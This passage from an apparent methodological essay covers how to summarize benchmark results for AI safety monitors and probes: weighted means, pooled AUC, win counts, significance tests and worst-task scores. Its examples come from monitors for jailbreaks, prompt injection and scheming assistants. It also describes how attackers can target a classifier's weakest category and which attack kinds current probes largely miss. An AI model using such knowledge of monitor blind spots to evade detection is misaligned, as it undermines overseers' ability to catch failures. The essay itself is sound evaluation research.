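The mean is the right summary when the weights match the traffic that the classifier will screen. Suppose a share q_i of the unsafe conversations on some service are of type i, and the gains in the table hold there too. Then the upgrade will catch q_1δ_1 + … + q_kδ_k more of every hundred unsafe conversations. Unevenness in the gains does not matter, because the sum already includes any losses, and a loss on a rare type lowers the sum only slightly.

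In a hypothetical chatbot without tools, 60% of the unsafe conversations are jailbreaks, 20% are sycophantic and 20% are controlling. Upgrade A would catch 17.6 more of every hundred unsafe conversations than the guard model alone, and upgrade B would catch 12.8 more. In a hypothetical coding agent, missing tools and hidden tool calls each account for 40% of the unsafe conversations, and insecure code accounts for the other 20%. There, upgrade A would catch 0.1 fewer per hundred than the guard model alone, and upgrade B would catch 3.5 more.

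A developer who doesn't know the exact traffic shares can still work out when each upgrade is the better choice. Upgrade B leads by an average of 3.2 points on the two tool-deception sets and insecure code, while upgrade A leads by an average of 4.25 points on the other four sets. With equal weights inside each group, A is better as long as tool deception and insecure code make up less than 57% of the unsafe traffic. Weighting all seven tasks equally treats that share as 43%.

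Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, show this kind of calculation as a triangular plot. They studied a benchmark of 19 image tasks in three categories: natural, specialized and structured. Each corner of the triangle stands for one category, each point inside stands for a way of dividing the weight among the three, and the colour at that point shows which model would come first. Grey areas mark weightings where the top two models are too close to separate, given their standard errors. A model called Rotation came sixth in the ordinary average, with 60.4% accuracy against 68.0% for the leader, but first when structured images carried most of the weight. A buyer who mainly needs a model for structured images would therefore miss the best one by choosing on the ordinary average.

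Weights can also reflect how bad each kind of miss is. A company that considers a missed scheming conversation ten times as bad as missed flattery can multiply scheming's share by ten before computing the mean. Artificial Analysis similarly advises that, for high-stakes uses, recall on the harms specific to a product matters more than aggregate F1.

Held-out tests stand in for failures nobody has seen yet, so the traffic shares of those failures are unknown. Equal weighting is therefore a convention, and the weight each kind of failure receives depends on how the benchmark's builders divided up the tasks. MOOD has two sets about deceptive tool use, which together receive two sevenths of the weight. If the builders had merged them, or weighted by family, that share would have been one sixth.

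### Pooled and averaged AUC

The sample-size mean of recall equals the recall on all the unsafe conversations put together. This isn't true of AUC, which is computed by comparing unsafe texts with safe ones in pairs. Averaging the AUCs of several datasets uses only pairs from the same dataset, while computing one AUC on the pooled texts also uses pairs from different datasets.

For example, the unsafe texts in one dataset might score 0.9 and 0.8 and the safe texts 0.7 and 0.6, while in another the unsafe texts score 0.4 and 0.3 and the safe texts 0.2 and 0.1. The classifier has an AUC of 1 on each dataset, so its average AUC is also 1. But when the datasets are pooled, the unsafe texts from the second score below the safe texts from the first. The classifier then ranks 12 of the 16 pairs of unsafe and safe texts correctly, for a pooled AUC of 0.75.

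David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, found a gap of this kind in practice. Their main subject is how ordinary typos disrupt probes, but they also ran a leave-one-dataset-out test of five probe designs on 29 datasets with 168,440 examples. Only seven of the datasets contain both safe and unsafe texts, so the AUC figures cover just those seven:

| Probe | What it reads | Mean AUC | Pooled AUC |
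|---|---|---:|---:|
| Attention | All tokens, with learned weights | 0.918 | 0.810 |
| MultiMax | All tokens, keeping the strongest signals | 0.879 | 0.839 |
| Mean Linear | Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| MLP | All tokens, through a small neural network, then averaged | 0.844 | 0.747 |
| Linear | The last token | 0.814 | 0.796 |

The MLP probe loses almost 10 points and falls from fourth place to last, behind the simplest probe in the study. The Attention probe loses even more and falls from first to third. David and colleagues conclude that the more complex probes still rank texts well within a dataset, but that their scores are not on a common scale across datasets. Pooling also penalizes such probes heavily because most of the pairs it compares contain texts from different datasets. Judging by the sizes and class shares the paper lists, only about one pair in eight comes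 from a single dataset.

Scores can shift between datasets for two reasons, and the pooled figure mixes them. A single probe may give generally higher scores to emails than to short questions, which would be a problem in deployment, where one threshold has to work for both. But leave-one-dataset-out testing also uses a different probe for each dataset, and each probe may have its own scale, which wouldn't affect a company that deploys only one. To separate the two causes, a researcher could hold out all seven datasets at once, train one probe on the remaining 22, and compute the pooled AUC from its scores. The mean AUC has the opposite weakness, since it measures performance as if each dataset could have its own threshold.

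Both AUC figures also leave out 22 datasets, including some with the worst results. At a threshold of 0.5, the MLP probe flagged nearly all the safe examples in two tool-use datasets, APIGen-MT and xLAM. The Attention probe did just as badly on APIGen-MT but classified 99.5% of xLAM as safe.

David and colleagues average accuracy over all 29 datasets, weighting each by its sample size. They reject the unweighted mean because the datasets range from 25 to 15,000 examples, so noise in the smallest ones would dominate, and because it doesn't represent a clear population. With their weights, MultiMax leads Attention 82.1% to 81.0%, but with equal weights Attention would lead 81.3% to 79.6%.

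The argument about noise is weak. Even with 25 examples, the standard error of an accuracy is at most 10 points, and because the dataset is one of 29, that adds only about a third of a point of error to the mean. The reversal comes mostly from two larger datasets of attacks on AI agents, AgentDojo with 5,000 examples and InjecAgent with 1,020. MultiMax scores almost 50 points below Attention on each. The lack of a clear population is a better objection, but it applies to the sample-size mean too. David and colleagues limited how many examples they took from each source, so OpenOrca, which has about three million, contributes 10,000, and its weight reflects that limit rather than how common such questions are.

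### How far a mean rests on a few tasks

One easy check on a mean is to leave out each task in turn and recompute it. Nobody has to retrain anything, because the calculation only drops rows from the results table. For MOOD with equal weights, using unrounded means for the last column:

| Task left out | Mean gain of A | Mean gain of B | A's lead over B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | +7.9 | +6.8 | +1.1 |
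| Jailbreaks | +5.2 | +4.9 | +0.4 |
| Missing tools | +9.2 | +7.6 | +1.6 |
| Hidden tool calls | +9.3 | +7.0 | +2.3 |
| Insecure code | +9.1 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| Scheming | +6.8 | +6.2 | +0.6 |
| Sycophancy | +7.5 | +7.3 | +0.2 |
| Controlling | +8.0 | +7.1 | +0.9 |

Jailbreaks contribute the most to both gains, supplying 43% of upgrade A's total and 39% of B's, even though the jailbreak test set is the smallest. Without it, both upgrades still improve on the guard model by about five points. A's lead over B depends more on the sycophancy set and almost disappears without it.

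The breakdown point, a concept from robust statistics, extends this check to several tasks at once. *Position* (Oh, 2026) applies it to benchmark rankings, where it is the smallest share of tasks whose removal would make the leader lose its lead. One can find it by subtracting the other method's score from the leader's on each task, then removing the tasks with the largest differences until the rest no longer add up to a positive number.

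Upgrade A leads B by 6.1 points on sycophancy, 5.3 on jailbreaks, 3.7 on scheming and 1.9 on controlling. It trails B by 1.2 points on insecure code, 2.0 on missing tools and 6.3 on hidden tool calls. These differences sum to +7.5. Removing sycophancy reduces the sum to +1.4, and removing jailbreaks as well reduces it to −3.9. On the remaining five tasks, B has the higher mean gain, at +5.1 against +4.3. Removing two of the seven tasks therefore reverses the ranking, which gives a breakdown point of 2/7, or 0.29.

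This measure is pessimistic because it is based on the most damaging removal. Only four of the 21 possible pairs of tasks would reverse the order if removed. But MOOD could easily have included a different set of seven failures, and that set would not have to be unusual to put B ahead.

### Three tests on ten leaderboards

Oh uses the breakdown point as one of three tests of whether a higher average supports the claim that one model is better than another. A comparison fails if any of these holds:

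- The standardized difference, d, is 0.2 or less. This is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences across tasks.
- The win rate, the share of tasks on which the leader scores better, is 0.6 or less.
- The breakdown point is 0.2 or less.

Oh took the first threshold from a convention for small effects and the third from robust statistics. The second is more lenient than the 0.75 that earlier researchers had proposed. Applied to the comparisons in this section, the tests give:

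| Comparison | Mean difference | d | Win rate | Breakdown point |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A over the guard model | +7.9 | 0.88 | 6/7 | 5/7 |
| B over the guard model | +6.8 | 1.15 | 7/7 | No removal reverses it |
| A over B | +1.1 | 0.24 | 4/7 | 2/7 |
| HaloGuard 4B over PolyGuard-Qwen | +5.1 | 0.79 | 5/7 | 4/7 |

A's lead over B is the only one that fails, because its win rate is 0.57. HaloGuard's lead passes all three tests even though most of it comes from two benchmarks. With seven tasks, the thresholds are coarse. A comparison passes the win-rate test only with at least five wins, and it fails the breakdown-point test only if removing a single task can end the lead.

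Oh ran the tests on ten public leaderboards, comparing every pair among the top 20 models on each (the top 14 on two of them). None of the leaderboards covers safety classifiers, but all rank models by average score.

| Leaderboard | Subject | Tasks | Pairs failing at least one test |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| HELM MMLU | Exam questions | 57 | 39% |
| Open VLM | Images and language | 29 | 42% |
| LiveBench | Language models | 21 | 44% |
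| Open ASR | Speech recognition | 8 | 46% |
| VBench | Video generation | 16 | 54% |
| TabArena, regression | Data tables | 13 | 58% |
| TabArena, multiclass | Data tables | 8 | 59% |
| TabArena, binary | Data tables | 30 | 61% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | Forecasting | 72 | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | Forecasting | 72 | 75% |

The last two rows use the same models and datasets and differ only in the measure of error. Squaring magnifies large errors, so a single odd dataset can dominate the average. Using more tasks did not help much. When Oh drew smaller samples of the 57 MMLU subjects, the failure rates were about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57.

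Oh says that more than half of the comparisons between top models fail, though that depends a little on how one counts. The average failure rate over the table's ten rows is 54%, but it falls to about 50% if each benchmark counts once, because TabArena appears three times and TSFM-Bench twice, and all five of those rows are above 58%. High failure rates are also expected among the best models, which are often nearly tied. On every leaderboard, the top model led the second by less than 2%. The results are good evidence that a higher average often comes without the other properties readers may assume, but weaker evidence about comparisons with a large lead, such as a new monitor against an old baseline.

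Oh also considers the objection that practitioners care only about which model is best on average, because an engineer with a deadline has to choose one model and the average is a reasonable guide. Oh agrees that averages help identify good models but denies that they justify claims of superiority. A school that picks a chemistry tutor by its average score over 57 subjects may get a model that is weak in chemistry. Oh argues that if practitioners need only the average, authors should state explicitly that they are reporting an average.

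The objection is right for an engineer whose traffic resembles the benchmark's mix of tasks. That engineer cares about the expected number of catches and has no reason to reject upgrade A because it wins on only four of seven tasks. The school's mean uses the wrong weights, and putting all the weight on chemistry would fix it. Oh's reply has more force for safety classifiers, because a developer preparing for unknown failures can't look up the right weights. If A ranks above B under some plausible weights and below it under others, the developer has little reason to prefer A for its extra 1.1 points.

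## The count of tasks improved

A mean gain can come mostly from one or two tasks, so papers often also count the tasks that improved, as evidence that the gain is broad. Feng and colleagues write that upgrade A raises average recall by 7 points and beats the guard model "on every dataset but one".

### Counts and means that disagree

On MOOD, upgrade A has a larger mean gain over the guard model than upgrade B, but A improves only six of the seven held-out tasks, while B improves all seven. A does worse than the guard model only on hidden tool calls, where its recall is 2.2% instead of 2.8%, a difference of about nine conversations in 1,488.

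The results of Fomin contain a starker reversal. He compared his standard probe, which is linear, with the small neural network and with a linear probe that reads the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. The table gives the standard probe's accuracy on each dataset when that dataset was held out, and how far the other two probes were above or below it:

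| Held-out dataset | Standard probe (%) | Neural network (points) | Autoencoder probe (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jayavibhav | 69.1 | +6.5 | +7.5 |
| AdvBench | 90.8 | +6.3 | +2.1 |
| Mosscap | 79.4 | +5.0 | −14.2 |
| HarmBench | 42.8 | +2.0 | −6.6 |
| SoftAge | 95.1 | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| InjecAgent | 98.9 | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| WildJailbreak | 78.6 | +1.0 | +2.1 |
| OpenOrca | 98.0 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| SafeGuard | 96.7 | +0.7 | −1.0 |
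| Deepset | 77.7 | +0.7 | +2.9 |
| Dolly | 99.6 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Qualifire | 77.8 | 0.0 | −1.3 |
| 10k Prompts | 92.4 | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| Enron | 82.6 | −1.5 | +3.1 |
| BIPIA | 63.1 | −3.0 | −37.0 |
| yanismiraoui | 55.8 | −10.2 | −13.9 |
| LLMail | 71.4 | −25.6 | −13.0 |
| *Mean* | *80.6* | *−0.9* | *−4.2* |

The standard probe has the best mean, but the neural network and the autoencoder probe each beat it on a majority of the datasets. The neural network does better on 11, ties on two and does worse on four. The autoencoder probe does better on nine and worse on eight, even though its mean is more than four points lower.

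The neural network's mean is below the standard probe's because of one dataset, LLMail. The network gains a total of 25.7 points on the 11 datasets where it wins, but loses 25.6 on LLMail alone, where it misses about 2,560 more of the 9,998 attacks. Without LLMail, its mean would be 0.7 points above the standard probe's. The autoencoder probe's deficit is spread across more datasets, and its mean would move ahead only if BIPIA, Mosscap, yanismiraoui and LLMail were all left out.

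A developer who needs to protect an email assistant should clearly prefer the standard probe to the neural network, because LLMail consists of attacks hidden in emails. The 11 wins are informative for someone who wants to know how the probe usually performs on a new dataset, but most of them are small. The network's median gain is 0.7 points.

### The choice of comparator

A count also depends on which other method the researcher compares against. Here is upgrade A against four of the other monitors that Feng and colleagues tested:

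| Upgrade A compared with | Tasks on which A has higher recall | Mean gain of A |
|---|---:|---:|
| Guard model with perplexity detector | 7 of 7 | +3.0 |
| Guard model alone | 6 of 7 | +7.9 |
| Guard model with uncertainty ratings | 5 of 7 | +5.2 |
| Upgrade B | 4 of 7 | +1.1 |

A beats the monitor with the perplexity detector on every task, but by only 3 points on average. It beats the plain guard model by more than twice as much on average, but on fewer tasks.

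Some leaderboards compare each model with every other model instead of choosing one comparator. A model's win rate is then the share of these comparisons, across all tasks, in which it scores better. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) uses win rates to rank forecasting models on 100 tasks. It also reports the average reduction in error, because win rates don't measure the size of a difference and change whenever somebody adds a model.

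MOOD shows how much the second problem can matter. If we compare only the guard model and the two upgrades, A and B each win 10 of their 14 comparisons, or 71%. Adding the monitor with the perplexity detector puts A ahead, 81% to 71%. Adding the monitor with uncertainty ratings instead puts B ahead, 74% to 71%, with a tie counted as half a win. Neither A's scores nor B's scores change when a monitor is added.

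### A minimum gain

A bare count treats a gain of 0.1 points like a gain of 23.7. Upgrade A's win on missing tools is a gain of 0.1 points. It caught ten of the 1,458 conversations and the guard model caught nine. (With the leaderboard's higher figure for A, the win would be a real one if the guard model's recall stayed the same.)

The usual remedy is to count only gains above some minimum. The next table does this for both upgrades over the guard model, and for the wins and losses of Fomin's neural network against his standard probe:

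| Smallest difference counted | Tasks improved by A | Tasks improved by B | Neural network's wins and losses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any | 6 | 7 | 11 and 4 |
| 1 point | 4 | 7 | 7 and 4 |
| 2 points | 4 | 6 | 4 and 3 |
| 5 points | 4 | 4 | 3 and 2 |
| 10 points | 3 | 2 | 0 and 2 |

A one-point minimum makes B's advantage in breadth much clearer, but a ten-point minimum puts A ahead. As the minimum rises, the neural network's large lead shrinks and then becomes a deficit, because most of its wins are small and two of its losses are large.

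Feng and colleagues also built the monitors on five other base models, which gives some idea of which wins are stable. These are upgrade A's results over the plain guard model for all six:

| Base model | Tasks improved | Improved by at least 1 point | Mean gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 4 | +6.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 4 | +7.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4 | 4 | +8.4 |
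| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 4 | +7.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 7 | 4 | +8.5 |

Upgrade A improves results on jailbreaks, scheming, sycophancy and controlling with every base model. On the two tool-deception sets and insecure code, it never gains more than 0.6 points. Across the six models, it has five wins, eight ties and five losses on these three sets. The count of six for Gemma 2 9B therefore probably overstates A's breadth, and four is a better description. But the mean gains on those four tasks range from 0.4 to 8.4 points, which the count doesn't show. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained the 27B model with unsuitable settings, which may explain its small gains.

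The minimum should be larger than the noise in a typical gain, and large enough to justify the new method's drawbacks. For upgrade B, those include false alarms on unfamiliar harmless text. On a test set of 1,458 conversations, a gain of one point means about 15 more catches, which may matter a great deal if the failure is scheming and very little if it is flattery. Researchers should choose the minimum before they see the results, since the choice can decide which method comes out ahead. Any minimum also creates an arbitrary boundary. If it is one point, the network's gain on WildJailbreak counts but its gain of 0.9 on OpenOrca doesn't. If researchers publish every gain, readers can apply their own minimum.

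### The sign test

When two equally good methods are compared on seven tasks, one will sometimes win six or all seven by luck. The sign test gives the probability of such a result, assuming that the tasks are independent and that each method is equally likely to win any of them.

Seven tosses have 2⁷ = 128 equally likely outcomes. Seven wins can happen in one way and six wins in seven ways, so

probability of six or more wins = (7 + 1)/128 = 0.0625.

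The two-sided p-value is twice this, or 0.125, because an equally lopsided result in the other method's favour would have been just as surprising. For seven wins out of seven, it is 2/128, or about 0.016. By the usual 5% standard, upgrade B's seven wins over the guard model are significant and upgrade A's six are not. But this is poor evidence that B is better than A, because the difference between the two results depends on about nine conversations on hidden tool calls. In the direct comparison, A wins four of the seven tasks, which is as close to even as seven tasks allow.

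With five tasks, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.06 even if the method improves on all five. Seven tasks are only a little better, because the method must improve on all seven to reach p < 0.05. A method that truly helps on 80% of tasks of some kind has about a 21% chance of doing that, so the test would usually miss a real and fairly broad improvement. Raising the chance of detecting it to 80% takes about 20 tasks.

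Hilton Boon and Thomson (2020), in *The effect direction plot revisited*, found the same limit when they applied the test to a review of whether warmer, more energy-efficient housing improves health. Five studies found better general health and one found worse, which gives a p-value of 0.22. Respiratory health had the same five-to-one split, but another four studies had mixed results and could not be included in the test. Hilton Boon and Thomson think the test is most useful as a warning against reading too much into a pattern from a few studies. They also mention a published objection that the coin-toss assumption does not hold in such reviews.

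A confidence interval for the share of tasks that improve is often easier to interpret. With the Wilson method, a standard method for proportions, six wins out of seven give a 95% interval from 49% to 97%, and seven out of seven give 65% to 100%. Shchur and colleagues instead use bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the tasks with replacement and recomputes the win rate each time. That works for 100 tasks with some wins and some losses, but it fails when all seven tasks improve, because every resampled set also contains only wins and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. A model of how the gains vary can also estimate the share of tasks that improve, using the sizes of the gains as well as their signs.

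### Demšar's recommendations

Much of the advice on comparing classifiers over several datasets goes back to Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006). He surveyed five years of papers from a leading machine learning conference and found that at most 10% of the relevant papers in any year averaged scores over datasets. He thought averages usually made little sense, because error rates on different problems may not be comparable and one extreme result can outweigh all the others. He made an exception for closely related problems, such as databases on the same disease from different hospitals.

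Demšar recommends counting wins, ties and losses, and splitting the ties evenly between the two methods. Fomin's neural network would then have 12 wins out of 17, one short of the 13 needed for significance at the 5% level. Some entries in Demšar's table of critical values fit a one-sided test, although the caption describes a two-sided one. For example, the table lists six wins out of seven as significant at the 10% level, but the two-sided p-value is 0.125.

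Counting wins doesn't require a common scale, so a researcher can count them across tasks that use different metrics. A rise in recall is a win whether it is measured in percentage points, relative change or log odds. However, the sign test doesn't use the size of the gains, so it has little power. Demšar therefore prefers the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, a compromise between a count and a mean. It ranks the gains and losses together by size, from smallest to largest, and compares the total rank of the gains with that of the losses.

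In the comparison of upgrade A with the guard model, the ranks are:

| Held-out task | Gain of A | Rank by size |
|---|---:|---:|
| Missing tools | +0.1 | 1 |
| Hidden tool calls | −0.6 | 2.5 |
| Insecure code | +0.6 | 2.5 |
| Controlling | +7.0 | 4 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | 5 |
| Scheming | +14.3 | 6 |
| Jailbreaks | +23.7 | 7 |

The ranks of A's gains add up to 25.5, and its only loss has a rank of 2.5. If the signs were random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. This is half the sign test's 12.5% because the loss is small. Between A and B, the totals are 17 and 11, which is consistent with chance (p = 0.69).

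For Fomin's two probes, the totals are 96.5 for the neural network and 56.5 for the standard probe, with a p-value of about 0.34. The network comes out slightly ahead, as it does in the count, because its 25.6-point loss on LLMail ranks only one place above its 10.2-point loss on yanismiraoui. Demšar wanted this resistance to extreme results, but it is a drawback in safety work if the extreme result is a kind of attack that the new classifier has largely stopped detecting.

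### Vote counting in medicine

Medical researchers call this kind of summary vote counting, and they distinguish between counting directions and counting significant results. McKenzie and Brennan (2024) set out the rules in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviews of treatments. When reviewers can't pool the effects, for instance because some studies report only a direction, they may count how many studies point towards benefit and how many towards harm. The count should ignore each effect's size and significance.

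In the chapter's invented example, 10 of 12 trials favour midwife-led care. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.039, and the interval for the proportion of effects favouring midwife-led care is 55% to 95%. McKenzie and Brennan warn that such a count doesn't measure how large the effects are, weights small and large studies equally, and has less power than methods that combine p-values. They want reviewers to report it alongside any available effect estimates. They also point out that a phrase like "most studies found" is vote counting, even if the writer did not intend it.

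McKenzie and Brennan call it unacceptable to count only the significant results. Whether a result is significant depends on the size of the study as well as the size of the effect. Suppose a new monitor raises recall from 47.5% to 52.5% on two tasks, one with 583 conversations, like MOOD's jailbreak set, and one with 2,203, like its sycophancy set. If we treat the two recall figures on each task as independent, the gain is about 1.7 standard errors on the smaller set and 3.3 on the larger one. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, only the gain on the larger set would be significant, although both gains are the same size.

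Adding tasks can make this kind of vote counting less likely to detect a real improvement. McKenzie and Brennan cite a 1998 result by Hedges and Vevea that its power tends towards zero as studies accumulate, unless the studies are large and the effects are at least moderate. For example, a method might help on every task, but the test sets might be so small that each has only a 40% chance of showing a significant result. If readers accept the method only when more than half of the tests are significant, they will accept it 29% of the time with seven tasks, 17% with 21 tasks and about 2% with 101.

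Demšar makes the same objection with a thought experiment in which one algorithm beats another on all of 1,000 datasets, but no single win is statistically significant. A count of significant wins would be zero, even though luck could not explain all 1,000 wins.

McKenzie and Brennan also reject rules that mix direction, statistical significance and size, such as a review that used significance where studies reported it and otherwise counted effects above 10%. Counting only tasks that reach a minimum gain is open to some of the same criticism, because the cut-off is a matter of judgment. It is easier to defend when the cut-off is the same for every task and the bare count and the gains are reported beside the result. Papers on safety classifiers can usually report every gain, so they don't need to give a count alone.

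### A lower bound on the count

Significance tests can still support a count if the researcher combines them properly. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) adapts a method from Benjamini and Heller that gives a lower bound on the number of tasks where a new method is truly better.

The count begins with a one-sided test on each of the k tasks. The p-value for task i, p_i, is the probability of a gain at least as large as the observed one if the new method were no better on that task. Simply counting the p-values below 0.05 leads to false claims. If the new method is no better on any task and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%, with seven tasks, and 58% with 17.

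Dror and colleagues test the k tasks jointly instead of separately. For each number u from 1 to k, they test the partial conjunction hypothesis that the new method is truly better on fewer than u tasks. Rejecting this hypothesis supports the claim that the method is better on at least u tasks.

To test it, sort the p-values from smallest to largest, p_(1) to p_(k), and set aside the u − 1 smallest. Those might all come from real improvements and the hypothesis could still be true. The question is then whether the remaining k − u + 1 p-values contain evidence of at least one more. Dror and colleagues give two ways to combine them:

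Bonferroni: p = (k − u + 1) × p_(u)

Fisher: p = the probability that a chi-squared variable with 2(k − u + 1) degrees of freedom is at least −2 × (ln p_(u) + … + ln p_(k))

Bonferroni's method uses only the smallest remaining p-value and corrects for how many remain. Fisher's method uses all the remaining p-values, so several moderately small ones can add up to strong evidence. The researcher starts at u = 1 and raises u until the combined p-value exceeds 0.05. The last u that passed is the lower bound on the number of improved tasks, and it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the true number.

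Here is the calculation for seven tasks with invented p-values:

| u | p_(u) | Bonferroni | Fisher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.024 | below 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.040 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.099 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

At u = 4, Bonferroni's method sets aside the three smallest p-values and multiplies the next, 0.03, by the four that remain. This gives 0.12, so the method counts only three tasks as improved. Fisher's method combines 0.03, 0.04, 0.20 and 0.60 into a statistic of 17.7 with eight degrees of freedom, which gives 0.024. It counts four tasks as improved, but not five. Counting the p-values below 0.05 would have given five.

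The lower bound does not show which tasks improved. For that, Dror and colleagues recommend the Holm procedure, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. In this example, it identifies the three tasks with the smallest p-values as improved.

The proper method can also give a higher number than the naive count. Dror and colleagues compared two parsers, Mate and Redshift, which are programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. Mate scored higher on all seven genres of English they tested, but by only 0.4 to 1.0 points. Just two of the p-values were below 0.05, and the other five were between 0.08 and 0.17. Bonferroni's method supports the claim that Mate is better on only one genre. Fisher's method supports at least five, because that many fairly small p-values would be unlikely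 by chance.

Fisher's method requires independent tests. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons with no true differences, 1,000 times over, and recorded how often each method wrongly found at least one improvement:

| Way of counting | Independent tests | Some tests correlated |
|---|---:|---:|
| p-values below 0.05 | 96.3% | 94.3% |
| Fisher | 2.1% | 23.4% |
| Bonferroni | 0.1% | 4.6% |

Bonferroni's method is the safer choice for MOOD because each monitor uses one threshold for all tasks. A threshold that happens to be too low raises recall on every task at once, even though the tasks share no conversations.

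Feng and colleagues don't publish p-values for each task, but one can calculate rough ones from their recall figures by treating the two monitors' results as independent. With Bonferroni's method, upgrade A beats the guard model on at least five of the seven tasks, and upgrade B beats it on all seven. A's fifth task is insecure code, where it made about 12 catches and the guard model made none. That difference is very unlikely to be luck, but it is only 0.6 points. To exclude gains this small, one can test whether each true gain exceeds one point instead of zero. A's lower bound then falls to four tasks, and B's stays at seven.

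These bounds apply only to the seven tasks in the benchmark. They also assume that each threshold gives exactly the intended false positive rate. Only about 22 flagged conversations determine each threshold, so the true rate could easily be 1.2% instead of 1%. Judging by the recall that Feng and colleagues report at other false positive rates, an error of that size would change upgrade B's average recall by about three points, enough to put its smaller gains in doubt, including the 3.9 points on sycophancy. Recomputing the threshold on many random resamples of the safe conversations would show how many of B's seven gains hold up.

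## The worst task

A monitor that improves on all seven held-out tasks can still catch almost nothing on one of them. Some researchers therefore also report the worst case, meaning the lowest score or the lowest gain in the table.

### Attackers and accidents

A mean weighted by expected traffic is accurate only if the mix of harmful requests stays the same once the classifier is running. But people who want harmful output can look for the kind of request on which the classifier is weakest and tell others what they find. As harmful traffic moves towards that kind of request, the mean increasingly overstates the protection. If all of it moved there, the classifier's overall recall would fall to its recall on that kind of request.

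Most services are probably somewhere in between. Suppose that a share a of harmful requests comes from people who have found the weakest kind, and that the rest are spread evenly. Then

expected recall = (1 − a) × mean recall + a × lowest recall.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports results on five kinds of requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe design used in most of the paper's experiments catches 83.5% on average and 57.5% of the kind it catches least often. Another design, found by an automated search program called AlphaEvolve, catches 82.9% on average and 68.0% of its worst kind. By this formula, the second design is better once a exceeds about 5%.

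The argument is strongest when the tasks are different routes to the same end, as they are here. It is weaker when the tasks are different harms, because someone who wants help with fraud gains nothing from a classifier that misses profanity. The lowest recall in a table is also not a guaranteed minimum, since attackers can try things that nobody tested. Fomin warns that a classifier can do well on held-out datasets and still fail against attackers who adapt to it.

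Many failures involve no attacker. In six of MOOD's seven held-out sets, the assistant itself misbehaves, and a monitor that is bad at catching flattery doesn't usually make the assistant flatter users more. Scheming may be an exception, since a scheming assistant tries to avoid detection. Accidental failures occur in proportion to traffic, so a traffic-weighted mean is the right summary for them.

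The Gemini paper's main measure is a weighted mean of error rates. False positive rates on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50 and miss rates a weight of 5, because real attacks are rare. (The published totals fit a weight of 2 for misses.) A plain attention probe has a weighted error of only 3.5%, although it misses 87.9% of attacks in very long inputs. The probe with the highest minimum recall catches at least 91% of every kind of attack, but it flags 44% of long harmless inputs. The lowest recall is therefore useful only alongside false positive rates, including those on unfamiliar harmless text.

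### Worst scores and worst gains

The lowest score and the lowest gain can lead to quite different impressions of the same monitor. On MOOD, with the recall figures of Feng and colleagues:

| Monitor | Lowest recall | Lowest gain over the guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0% (insecure code) | – |
| Upgrade A | 0.6% (insecure code) | −0.6 points (hidden tool calls) |
| Upgrade B | 1.8% (insecure code) | +1.8 points (insecure code) |

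Upgrade B still misses more than 98% of the insecure code, even though it improves on the guard model on every task and so counts as a safe replacement when judged by its lowest gain. Upgrade A's one loss is about one standard error, so it could easily be noise.

Fomin's neural network has the reverse pattern. Its lowest accuracy is 44.8%, against 42.8% for the standard probe, both on HarmBench. The lowest score therefore favours the network, but only by eight of HarmBench's 400 prompts. Its lowest gain is a 25.6-point loss on LLMail. The lowest gain matters most to a developer replacing a classifier that people already rely on, while the lowest score matters more for deciding whether a system is protected well enough to release.

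The weakest task also depends on the underlying model. Fomin's probes detect 98.9% of the injections in InjecAgent using Llama-3.1-8B's activations, but none using Qwen-3.5-2B's. With the larger Llama-3.3-70B, they detect 28.7% or 64.8%, depending on the layer. Even with the 8B model, reading the prompt's final token instead of the user's last token makes LLMail the weakest dataset and raises accuracy on HarmBench from 43% to 65%.

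Guard models also differ in which category they handle worst. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) measured the recall of 14 models on eight categories of harm. Profanity was the weakest category for seven models, threats for four, violence for two and health misinformation for one. MD-Judge caught 99% of the violent texts and 43% of the profane ones, while EthicalEye caught 19% and 92%. A developer therefore can't assume that one classifier's weakness will appear in another.

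Harsh and colleagues also found cases where the ranking of classifiers depends on the summary statistic. MD-Judge has a higher overall recall than Granite Guardian (70.9% to 68.8%) but a lower minimum recall (43.1% to 51.6%). Granite Guardian also flags fewer safe texts, so a stricter threshold for flagging text does not explain MD-Judge's lower minimum.

### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-case summaries have a longer history in research on image and text classifiers. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied a method called Group DRO. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples. Group DRO divides the training data into known groups and minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

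minimize over classifiers f: max over groups g of (average loss of f on group g).

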